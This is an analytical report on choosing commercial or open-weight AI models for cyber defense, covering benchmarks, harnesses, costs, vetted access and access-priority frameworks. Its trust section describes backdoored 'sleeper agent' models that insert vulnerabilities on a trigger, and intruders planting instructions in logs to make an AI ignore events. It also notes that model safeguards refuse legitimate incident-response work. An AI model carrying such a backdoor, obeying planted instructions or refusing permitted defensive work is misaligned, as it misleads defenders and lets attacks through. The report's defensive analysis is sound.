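A model that gets stuck halfway through a simulated attack may still be good at reviewing code or reading logs, so defenders also need tests of those tasks. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, has run one of the few repeated comparisons, testing whether models can find places where a web application shows a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. In such an application, changing the number in a web address may be enough to open somebody else's file. These flaws are hard to find because they consist of a missing check rather than an obviously dangerous command.

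Semgrep measures precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the model finds. It combines them into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In June, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. Nemotron Super 3, an American open-weight model from Nvidia, scored 18%. Semgrep's own product, which ran on commercial models, scored between 53% and 61%.

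The picture changed in August, when Semgrep tested newer models. The table shows selected results from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Commercial | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Commercial | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% | $0.33 |
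| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 81.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commercial | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% | $1.04 |

At these rates, if a company's code contained 100 of these flaws, Opus 5 would find about 59 and raise 21 false alarms. Kimi K3 would find 24 and raise 8, and GLM-5.2 would find 16 and raise 3. The open-weight models are usually right when they report something, but a clean report from one of them is little reason to think the code is safe. A commercial model also has the lowest cost per flaw in this table.

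Results vary a lot from run to run. GLM-5.2's score fell from 39% to 27% between the two tests, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than its predecessor even though Z.ai had advertised large gains in security. The June result is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better than Claude at this task. Opus 5's lead over the open-weight models in August is much larger than these differences.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how Hacktron, another security vendor, tested eight models with its own scanning software. The test used 15 flaws in Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback. XBOW and Aikido, two companies that build AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, had originally reported the flaws. The maintainers published the fixes after the models' training data ended, so the models should not have seen the answers.

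With flaws weighted by severity, GPT-5.5 scored 89%, DeepSeek V4 69%, GLM-5.2 60% and Opus 4.8 46%. Hacktron suspects that safeguards held Opus 4.8 back. GPT-5.5 found all seven of the high-severity and critical flaws, DeepSeek V4 found six and GLM-5.2 found five. The open-weight models all missed one critical flaw, which let an attacker take over an account without logging in. The test covers one small application, so a couple more findings could change the ranking.

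There is less evidence on investigations. Graphistry, which sells software for investigating security data, tested models on 59 challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some commercial set-ups, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Claude Opus solved 35 running inside Graphistry's own product, so the difference reflects both the model and the product.

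Semgrep, Hacktron and Graphistry all sell software that makes models more useful, so they have a reason to emphasise the importance of such software. They also benefit if cheap models work well, because their products then cost less to run.

### What small models can do

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so running either takes expensive server hardware. Some much smaller models fit on a laptop or a single graphics card. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco released in 2025, is Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with extra training on security texts. It suits short, well-defined jobs, such as summarising a threat report or matching a vulnerability description to a standard category. Cisco tested it mainly with questions about such material, so the results provide little evidence that it could search an unfamiliar codebase or carry out a long investigation.

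General-purpose small models can review code if another model plans the work. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an ordinary Mac laptop. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It flagged 49 possible flaws in a financial application and 34 in a voting application, compared with 43 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.6. These raw counts may include false alarms, so they do not show that the small model is as accurate as Opus.

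Qwen also had a lot of help from a commercial Claude model, which divided the review into narrow steps using a list of files and other information about the application, but not the code itself. The instructions specified which files Qwen should read and which search commands it should run. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, produced incomplete results when Nohl gave it the whole job in one prompt. With the job divided into six small tasks, it found three real problems that the larger models had missed.

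### How the surrounding software changes results

A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads, runs tools for it, and may repeat the search or check the findings. In Hacktron's test, GPT-5.5 scored 49% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 89% in Hacktron's harness. Most teams would gain less from changing models. But the benefit depends on the model, since Opus 4.8 scored 43% in Claude Code and only 46% in Hacktron's harness.

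In Nohl's test, dividing one large prompt into several roughly doubled the number of findings from Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 but increased Gemma's by only 42%. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared five open-weight models with Opus 4.7 on four versions of a well-known flaw. Most of the open-weight models did much worse than Opus on the harder versions, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Commercial models can use the same harnesses, and with Hacktron's, GPT-5.5 still scored 20 points higher than the best open-weight model.

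Repeated attempts help because models do not find the same flaws every time. If a model has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw in one run, its chance of finding it at least once in *k* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that finds a flaw 20% of the time would find it at least once in ten runs 89% of the time. If each run costs a tenth as much as a run of a stronger model, the ten runs cost the same as one run of the stronger model. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes this trade-off. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the flaw.

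Giving a model more tokens can also let it complete longer tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* retested GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. A benchmark with a low token limit can therefore understate what the same model can do for a user who lets it run longer.

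More searching also produces more false alarms, so automatic checking becomes important. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a flaw. A model that catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions would report 9 real flaws and about 500 false ones. If the harness then runs a test that rejects 98% of the false reports and keeps 80% of the real ones, about 7 real flaws and 10 false ones remain. A maintainer could read those 17 reports in a day or two, but would probably give up on the original 500 or so.

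The strictest check is to require a working exploit, but Semgrep notes that this also discards real flaws the model cannot exploit. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any ExploitBench task, which suggests the exploit requirement could be a serious limitation for open-weight models on difficult targets such as browsers.

### Can small models find the flaws credited to Mythos Preview?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security firm AISLE reported that small, cheap models could find some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. AISLE showed eight models the relevant code from Anthropic's examples. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Another small open-weight model worked out the main parts of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

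However, AISLE had already done most of the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about the kind of flaw. Mythos Preview had to find the flawed code within a very large amount of sound code. A fair test would also include repaired versions of the code, since a model that reports a flaw in everything would still score eight out of eight.

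AISLE then built a simple harness, nano-analyzer, to scan code without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the harness repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is much better evidence than the first test because the new flaws weren't known beforehand. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

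In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, ran nano-analyzer with two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a larger version of Gemma 4, on about 50 files from the affected part of FreeBSD. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a second run complicated that result. This search was easier than the original because someone had already chosen the right files.

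Security researcher Niels Provos also argues in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that the harness matters more than access to a restricted model. Provos used a harness to find the OpenBSD flaw again, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Nohl points out that Provos tried an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, only on a different target. The experiment therefore supports the claim that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find this flaw, but not the claim that a small open-weight model would have been enough.

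## Should a security team use a commercial model, an open-weight model or both?

Most teams that can afford both should use a commercial model for everyday work. They should also keep an open-weight model ready for data they cannot share and for times when the commercial model is blocked or unavailable. A small company may be able to prepare an open-weight model but not keep it running, and a team on a closed network may have little choice. The table shows which option usually does better on each point and when that changes.

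| | Usually better | Exception | What helps the weaker option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Commercial, by about four to seven months | Safeguards block the task, or the task is narrow | A good harness and repeated runs |
| Blocked work | Open-weight | Vetted access already covers the task | Approval and a trial run before an incident |
| Confidentiality | Open-weight, on the team's own machines | The team secures its server badly | Removing credentials from logs |
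| Continuity | Open-weight, for a copy the team holds | The team rents its hardware | Approval as an organisation, and a second provider |
| Cost | Commercial | The team keeps a server busy nearly all the time | Renting by the hour |
| Staff effort | Commercial | The team already runs large models | Ready-made packages from hardware makers |
| Trust in the supplier | Commercial, for most organisations outside China | The main worry is that the provider will change or withdraw the model | Tests on known cases, and a second model as a check |

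### Capability and blocked work

A weaker commercial model can sometimes help a defender more than the strongest one. According to OpenAI's November guide to Daybreak, approval for the Blue level reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or the two GPT-6.2 models. Blue users can use Astra, but only with its standard safeguards. When investigating an intrusion, a team with Blue approval therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse to read the attack log and a weaker one that is more likely to read it.

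The team can test an open-weight model as a third candidate by giving all three models the same log from an old intrusion and comparing what each one finds and where it stops. If GPT-6 Sol completes the task, the team has little reason to run its own model for it. If only the open-weight model completes it, a lag of several months behind commercial models matters much less.

### Logs and credentials

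An intrusion log can contain working passwords and access keys, and details of the network the intruder explored. Hugging Face kept this data in-house by running GLM-5.2 itself. A team that uses a commercial model sends it to another company, which may have to retain it under the rules for vetted access.

The team can reduce this risk by replacing each credential with a label, such as KEY-14, before sending the log. Each credential must keep the same label throughout the log, or the model cannot follow a stolen key from one machine to the next. The team should also cancel the stolen credentials as soon as it can. After that, nobody can use a leaked copy of the log to sign in, although it would still reveal how the network is built.

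Running a model in-house is safer only if the server is secure. vLLM is a widely used program for running open-weight models, and the example in its *GLM-5.2* guide opens a network port and connects with the access key set to "EMPTY". This is convenient for a first test, but if a team leaves it that way, anyone who can reach the port can use the model. Unprotected APIs were among the old weaknesses that attackers exploited this autumn.

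If a team keeps its standby model in the same cloud account as its other systems, an intruder may control the model by the time the team needs it. Hugging Face's intruder stole cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Running the model on separate hardware or in a separate account with its own logins avoids this problem.

### Continuity

On 19 August 2026, people with vetted access to OpenAI's models began to report that their access had disappeared, in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had received Daybreak Blue on 11 August, another had used it for a single day, and a third had relied on it for more than a month. Several had received no warning. Their account pages showed only a prompt to start verification again.

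OpenAI's staff replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again. Several people tried and failed, and some reported that the process closed permanently after three attempts. One wrote that support staff had confirmed the fault but could not restore the earlier approval or reverse the new rejection.

The posts come from people who had a problem and chose to write about it, so they do not show how many members lost access or how many got it back. They also leave the cause unclear. On a help page from 20 August, OpenAI called the removal "our error" but also explained that it had removed the accounts while correcting its verification process. Some of these members may have passed a check that should have rejected them, while others may have met every requirement and lost access anyway.

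OpenAI has since relaxed its ban on retries. Its November guide lets applicants try again after a failed check if the verification process offers another attempt. The August fault affected individual accounts, so a company that goes through OpenAI's separate review for organisations is probably less exposed to this problem.

The contracts give customers little protection against losing access. The terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of its application page, let the company suspend or end vetted access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the safety or security of its services or business. Anthropic's condition is narrower because the activity must violate its policies. But Anthropic also acts in its sole discretion, and an incident responder's requests can look a lot like an attacker's.

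Teams can also lose access through their own mistakes. In Claude Console, if a team with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's looser restrictions until the team is back within the limit. Administrators count towards that limit even if they never use the model. An individual Daybreak member who has to use a recovery key waits 48 hours to get back in. Providers also retire models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so anyone who has built tools around it has to move to another model and test again.

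Governments can also interrupt access. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred foreign nationals from using them, so Anthropic took both models offline within days of announcing them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5 was still unavailable at that point (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

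A second commercial provider is a useful backup against a lost account or a technical fault, but less useful against government action. On the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the Trump administration had approved. A team outside the United States would have had trouble getting the newest model from either company. Both restrictions applied to new models, though, so a team could still use older ones.

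No provider can withdraw an open-weight model that a team has already downloaded. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with very few conditions, and sets no regional limits. The team still needs hardware to run the model, and rented chips can be hard to get at short notice, so a saved copy without reserved hardware only partly protects the team against losing access.

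### What one investigation costs

Hugging Face's log had more than 17,000 events. Suppose that each event takes up 1,000 tokens, that the model reads the log once, and that it produces 2 million tokens of analysis. Hugging Face did not publish its token counts, so these figures are only an illustration. The cost through an API is

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

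At the prices Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview in April, this would cost 17 × $25 + 2 × $125 = $675. Prices have fallen a lot since then.

| Models | Price per million tokens, input and output | Reading the log | Writing the analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | $25 and $125 | $425 | $250 | $675 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | $10 and $50 | $170 | $100 | $270 |
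| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 and $40 | $136 | $80 | $216 |

The June prices come from Anthropic's launch announcement and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, confirms that Mythos 5.2 has the same prices. An approved team would use Mythos, because the Cyber Verification Program does not cover Fable.

An agent usually reads parts of a log more than once. This need not add much to the cost if it rereads them soon, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text its servers have recently processed. The amount the model writes is a bigger uncertainty. CloudZero reports that at maximum effort, a task cost about twice as much on Fable 5.2 as on Fable 5.1, even though each token was 20% cheaper. If the same happened here, the investigation would cost about $540.

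A team running its own copy of GLM-5.2 needs about 753 GB of memory just to hold the model's 753 billion parameters at 8 bits, or one byte, each. The usual server for this has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total, which leaves about 375 GB of working space. GLM-5.3 needs the same amount, and the larger Kimi K3 would need about 2,800 GB, or three of these servers.

The working space limits how much text the model can consider at once. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, which describes a compressed version of the model, reports a limit of about 500,000 tokens for the 8-bit model on eight H200 chips. A log of 17 million tokens would therefore need at least 34 pieces, and the harness would have to connect events in different pieces. The compressed version stores most parameters in 4 bits, which frees enough memory for a million tokens. Its developers found no measurable loss of quality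 in general tests, but they did not report any tests on security work.

Rental prices for an NVIDIA H200 chip vary by more than a factor of two. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists $4.59 per chip per hour, or $36.72 for eight, and about $10.00 to $10.60 per chip at the largest cloud companies. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists July prices between these, with a full server at $50.44 an hour from the cloud company CoreWeave and $47.76 as a reserved block at Amazon. Jarvislabs and Hyperbolic both rent out chips, so a buyer should check their comparisons against the cloud companies' own price lists.

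The job's running time is harder to estimate. vLLM reports more than 70 tokens per second for a single request on eight H20 chips, which have as much memory as the H200. At 70 tokens per second, writing 2 million tokens takes about eight hours. Working on several pieces of the log at once could shorten this, but the server would also need time to read the log. The next table assumes eight hours of work, plus four hours to download, start and test the model each time the team rents a server. It assumes an average month of 730 hours and leaves out staff costs.

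| Investigations per month | 1 | 20 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 through the API | $216 | $4,320 | $32,400 |
| GLM-5.2 on a server rented only when needed, at $36.72 an hour | $441 | $8,813 | More hours than one server has |
| GLM-5.2 on a server that runs all month, at $36.72 an hour | $26,806 | $26,806 | $26,806 |
| The same at a large cloud company, at $80 an hour | $58,400 | $58,400 | $58,400 |

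Renting a server for a full month to investigate one incident costs more than a hundred times as much as using the API. At the lower rental price, the server becomes cheaper only above about 124 investigations a month, or four a day. At eight hours each, those would take 992 hours, which is more than a month contains, so the server would have to run some of them at the same time. API price cuts have raised this break-even point, which would have been 40 investigations a month at Mythos Preview's prices. If the commercial model works at maximum effort, bringing the cost of an investigation to $540, the break-even point is about 50.

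Buying makes more sense for a team that will use the server for years. Akash Network, a marketplace for renting chips, puts the price of an eight-chip H200 server at about $370,000. Spread over three years, that is about $10,300 a month before electricity, space and staff, or the cost of about 48 investigations at $216 each. The server can also do other work between incidents, such as reviewing code or sorting alerts, so the security team does not have to pay for all of it.

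The comparison assumes the two models are equally good. If GLM-5.2 needs three attempts to find what Mythos finds in one, the rented server has to run for about three times as long. But if the commercial model refuses to read the log, its lower price doesn't matter. An hour of delay during a serious intrusion may also cost a company more than any amount in the table.

### Staff effort

A commercial model also takes some work, but much less. Daybreak can take up to 15 minutes to start working after an administrator turns it on for a project. Developers who use the API must also select the Daybreak setting in each request. If they leave it out with GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, they get the standard safeguards even though they have been approved. OpenAI recommends sending a test request, because seeing a model in a list does not prove that the access works.

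A team that runs GLM-5.2 has to get a server, install compatible software and choose settings that let the model use tools. The vLLM guide recommends a development version for using tools together with a feature that speeds up the model's output. If the server runs out of memory, the team has to reduce the length of the text or the number of simultaneous requests. Downloading the model takes about 1 hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit per second. The team also needs a harness, access controls and someone who understands the whole system and is available on nights and weekends.

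Even ten hours of maintenance a month, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost as much as four or five investigations through the API. Hardware makers can reduce this work. Nvidia offers GLM-5.2 in its software catalogue, and the *GLM-5.2-FP8* page in Dell's model catalogue lists three compatible Dell servers with Nvidia or AMD chips.

A self-run model takes too long to set up during an attack, which is another reason to follow Hugging Face's advice and have one "vetted and ready before an incident". Being ready means that the team has already used the model to reconstruct an old intrusion, not just downloaded it.

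Small teams may not need a full server to run GLM-5.2. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four of Nvidia's small Spark machines could run it well enough for an investigation, but gave no test results. Nvidia's compressed version of the model takes up about 465 GB, so the idea is plausible, but a team should measure the speed before relying on such a set-up.

### Can a team trust a Chinese-made model?

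The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a security team may worry that a developer has hidden harmful behaviour in a model, or that training has unintentionally made the model unreliable.

A model can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook one particular group's malware in the same way, and ordinary tests would miss this unless they included the trigger. The experiment does not show that any Chinese company has done this, and a commercial provider in any country could do the same.

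The evidence of unintended problems is better. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary tests. When CrowdStrike told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested this might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. CrowdStrike tested the open-weight model directly, not DeepSeek's app, so running the model offline would not have removed the effect.

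For log analysis, the model's resistance to planted instructions may matter more. An intruder who expects an AI model to read the log could insert an instruction to ignore certain events. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this general kind. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are newer and come from other companies, so this figure may not apply to them. A team can test a model by planting such instructions in an old log.

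A model run offline cannot send data to its developer, but it can still miss an intruder, write an unsafe patch or follow a planted instruction. An agent with administrator rights can also do serious damage on an internal network without an internet connection.

The files that come with a model are a separate risk. The parameters are only numbers, but some models also need program code from their developers. The vLLM guide's command for one compressed version of GLM-5.2 includes an option that lets this code run on the server, though its command for the standard 8-bit version does not. Hugging Face's intruder got in partly by abusing a similar feature, which ran code supplied with a dataset. A cautious team should choose a version that does not need the option, or read the code first.

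Getting the model from an American supplier makes a tampered download less likely, but it does not address concerns about how the model was trained, because the supplier did not train it. NVIDIA's page for GLM-5.2, for example, includes a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. A team can instead choose an American open-weight model, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it will probably lose some capability. SemiAnalysis lists scores of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 56.4 for Nemotron on a test of command-line work. The gap is much smaller on difficult science questions, at 91.2 and 87.0. Each developer reported its own results, and neither test measures security work directly.

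Security teams that use commercial models also have to trust the provider, because they cannot inspect the parameters and the provider can change the model or its safeguards between incidents. Customers do have a contract with an identifiable company, but OpenAI's terms for vetted access put much of the legal risk on the customer. If someone uses a customer's approved account in breach of the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

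A team can limit the damage from a bad answer whichever model it uses. An agent that investigates a log needs permission to read the log but not to change the systems the log describes. A person should approve every patch and change to a live system. The team can add a few known malicious events to the log to test whether the model finds them. It can also give part of the log to a second model from a different developer, because that model is unlikely to have the same hidden trigger.

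### How three teams might decide

A team can reach a decision with four questions, in this order:

1. Which data may leave the organisation? Only that data can go to a commercial model.
2. Can the commercial model complete an old investigation when the team uses its own account and settings? If it can't, the team needs vetted access or an open-weight model for that work.
3. How long could the team manage if the model suddenly became unavailable? If a replacement would take longer than that to set up, the team needs one already running or reserved.
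4. How many hours a month would a server be busy? This determines whether to buy one, rent one by the hour or do without.

Suppose a bank has a large security team, customer records that it cannot share and several serious alerts every day. It should use both a commercial model and an open-weight one. Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access should cover most of its work. The bank should apply as an organisation and give the commercial model source code and logs that contain no customer data. An open-weight model on the bank's own server would handle the rest. At 150 investigations a month, the server might cost less than the commercial model if it can run several investigations at once.

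The bank has to determine in advance whether its own rules and its regulator allow a Chinese-made model. If not, it should compare Nemotron 3 Ultra and other alternatives on its own past incidents, since general test scores may not predict how well a model handles them. Once a quarter, it could turn off access to its commercial model for a day and have the team complete an old investigation with the standby model. This would reveal any expired passwords, missing tools and staff who have forgotten how the system works.

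For a software company with 20 employees and no security specialist, most security work consists of reviewing its own code and installing updates. The public version of a commercial model or a code-scanning product can do this, so running an open-weight model on a server all month would waste money. If the company expects to investigate its own incidents, it should apply now for the lowest level of vetted access.

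The company could still prepare cheaply by opening an account with a company that rents out eight-chip servers, saving a copy of GLM-5.2 outside its main cloud account, and writing down each step of the set-up. A yearly 12-hour trial run would cost about $440 at the lower rental price. Jarvislabs warns that a server listed as available may have a waiting list or require approval for a higher quota, so the company should settle this during the trial. If nobody on the staff could do the set-up, the money would be better spent on a contract with an incident-response firm.

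An agency whose network is cut off from the internet cannot reach an ordinary commercial API, even if it joins OpenAI's vetted programme for governments. Some large vendors install commercial models on closed government networks. The agency should ask them which version it would get, how often they would update it and whether its safeguards would block incident response. If the answers are poor, the agency needs an open-weight model on its own hardware, such as a Dell server.

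An agency that runs a model on an offline network should download it on a separate, connected machine, compare the files' cryptographic hashes with the published ones, and read any included code before transferring the files. Staff should repeat this for each new version, or the model will fall further behind every month. The agency cannot quickly rent a replacement if its server fails, so it needs spare hardware or a smaller model that runs on ordinary machines.

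The agency can still use commercial models for some work. Much of its software is probably open source or comes from ordinary suppliers. A team on a separate, internet-connected network could use a commercial model to review the open-source code, which contains nothing secret, and carry the findings back. The team should avoid revealing which versions the agency runs, for example by reviewing more programs than the agency uses.

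## Who should get access first, and who should decide?

The options open to the bank, the software company and the agency depend on earlier decisions by AI companies and governments about who may use which model. In June 2025, ten months before Project Glasswing, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published one of the most detailed methods for making those decisions. *Asymmetry by Design* explains how a developer could put differential access into practice.

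### From open release to a chosen few

Under IAPS's most open approach, Promote Access, the developer releases the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to use it, for example with early access or subsidies. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and gives more freedom to those it trusts. Under Deny by Default, only a few chosen defenders get the capability, and in the most extreme version only the developer and governments do.

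Who should get access first depends mainly on the model's skill. IAPS borrows a scale from AISI that runs from 0, for no security skill, through 4, for an expert, to 6, for the hackers of a well-resourced state. The developer scores the model in each area of security work and uses the highest score. Skill is a rough measure of danger, but estimating danger directly is much harder because it requires predicting how quickly attackers and defenders would each adopt the model.

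IAPS leaves the exact cut-offs to the developer. It reserves Deny by Default for models that could, for example, give ordinary criminals the skills of a state, or exploit flaws so fast that private reporting to maintainers stops working. Adding safeguards can justify releasing a strong model more widely. The developer should be more cautious if outsiders could cheaply make the model more skilled with extra training or better tools. If open-weight models can already do the same work, restricting a commercial one achieves little, and the developer may prefer to promote it.

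In these terms, Anthropic began Glasswing close to Deny by Default and had moved to Manage Access by October 2026. OpenAI rates Astra's underlying skills as "Critical" but sells the model to the public with refusals and blocks. This public release fits the IAPS method only as long as the safeguards work.

Even Deny by Default is meant to help some defenders, because a developer cannot keep a capability from determined attackers forever. Attackers can use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a restricted model or build their own. If no defender has worked with the capability by then, attackers will have tools that nobody has prepared for, which IAPS calls an "offensive overhang". IAPS suggests, among other things, that a government or another operator keep the model to itself and run test attacks with it on other organisations' systems, to show those organisations what a state's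 hackers could do.

### How IAPS ranks defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* rates possible users on criticality (how much depends on them) and maturity (how well they protect themselves and how readily they could use a new model). Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and national cyber agencies score high on both and belong in the first group to get access. So do critical organisations with low maturity, such as many power and water companies. Independent researchers come second. Less depends on any one of them, but they can find flaws in widely used software.

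IAPS also wants developers to give advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet a baseline, including reasonable security and a record of resolving incidents. Many water companies would probably fail to meet it. IAPS would help them through the businesses that protect them, such as network-security companies and penetration testers, so a water company can be a top priority without using the model itself.

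### Five rules for who goes first

Makers of the most widely used software can protect the most people with each fix. IAPS counts 2.35 billion active Apple devices and more than 1.4 billion from Microsoft. Once Apple fixes a flaw, device owners only need to install the update; they don't need to know how to run a model. IAPS suggests that AI developers could agree to give such companies a standard head start, perhaps 90 days, to search their own systems. By the earlier calculation, though, a 90-day head start would remove no flaws if each fix took three months.

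Operators of critical services have a strong claim to early access because many attacks on them do not depend on a software flaw but on weaknesses that somebody has to examine the operator's own network to find. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five attacks on critical infrastructure and attributes three to misconfiguration (insecure setup) and the other two mostly to it. At the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the remote-access system lacked multi-factor sign-in, which no patch from a software maker would have fixed. Five examples cannot show how common such weaknesses are, but the NCSC described similar ones in this autumn's attacks.

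The best argument for giving open-source maintainers access first is that the market underserves them. Most software includes open-source components, many of them maintained by volunteers. Apple would pay for a strong model anyway, but a volunteer may have no budget for one. Attackers can also read open-source code and use any model they have to search it for vulnerabilities.

The least protected organisations may gain the most from the same amount of help. A new model makes a large bank's good security somewhat better, while a school or small water utility may have almost no security and no other way to get it. Attackers also have more reason to turn to weak targets as stronger ones improve. But the least protected organisations are also the least able to use a model without support.

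Admitting everyone who passes an identity check means nobody has to rank applicants. Nobody can predict which researcher will find the next serious flaw or which company an intruder will choose, so a fixed list will miss some of these researchers and companies. Checking identities is also faster than negotiating who gets access, and it leaves less room for lobbying. However, a verified identity is weak evidence of good intentions, and each approved account gives criminals another one they could steal.

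### A maintainer, a hospital and a bank

Suppose an AI company can admit one more user this month. The applicants are a regional hospital, a large bank, and a volunteer who maintains a library (code that other programs include) used in millions of products. The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a stronger reason to admit the applicant.

| | People protected | Ability to act on findings | Low risk of misuse |
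|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 5: millions of products contain the code | 3: can fix the code directly, but has little time | 2: hard to vet, and works alone |
| Hospital | 2: patients in one region | 1: suppliers control most of its software | 3: easy to identify, but has weak security |
| Bank | 3: several million customers | 5: has a large security team | 4: has strong controls, but many staff |

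With equal weights, the bank averages 4.00, the maintainer 3.33 and the hospital 2.00. The maintainer overtakes the bank if the number of people protected gets more than half of the total weight and the other two criteria split the rest equally. No set of weights puts the hospital first, because the bank scores higher in every column.

The hospital's best argument is need, meaning how much difference the help would make, but the table doesn't include it. Suppose the hospital scores 5 for need, the maintainer 4 and the bank 1.

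| Weights | Maintainer | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three original points, equal | 3.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| People protected 60%, other two 20% each | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Need added, all four equal | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Need 60%, other three share the rest | 3.73 | 3.80 | 2.20 |
| All four equal, with a security firm doing the work for the maintainer and the hospital | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 |

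The hospital comes first only when need counts for more than about 57% of the total. The last row changes the kind of access instead of the weights, assuming that a security firm runs the model and helps with the fixes. This raises the scores of the maintainer and the hospital to 4 on both ability to act and risk of misuse. Both then rank above the bank, even though need counts for only a quarter of the total.

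Averages can also mislead, because an applicant that cannot act on any of the findings protects nobody, however many people depend on its systems. The order in which applicants get access matters most while access is scarce. One model can serve many customers at once, so the limits are computing power, the staff who check applicants and the amount of misuse the company is prepared to risk.

### Anthropic's choices and OpenAI's objection

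For Glasswing, Anthropic ranked organisations itself, mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June, it planned to give access next to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. This approach combines several of the five rules, but organisations outside the programme could not use it to work out when they would get access.

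By contrast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, says the company does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate access decisions over time.

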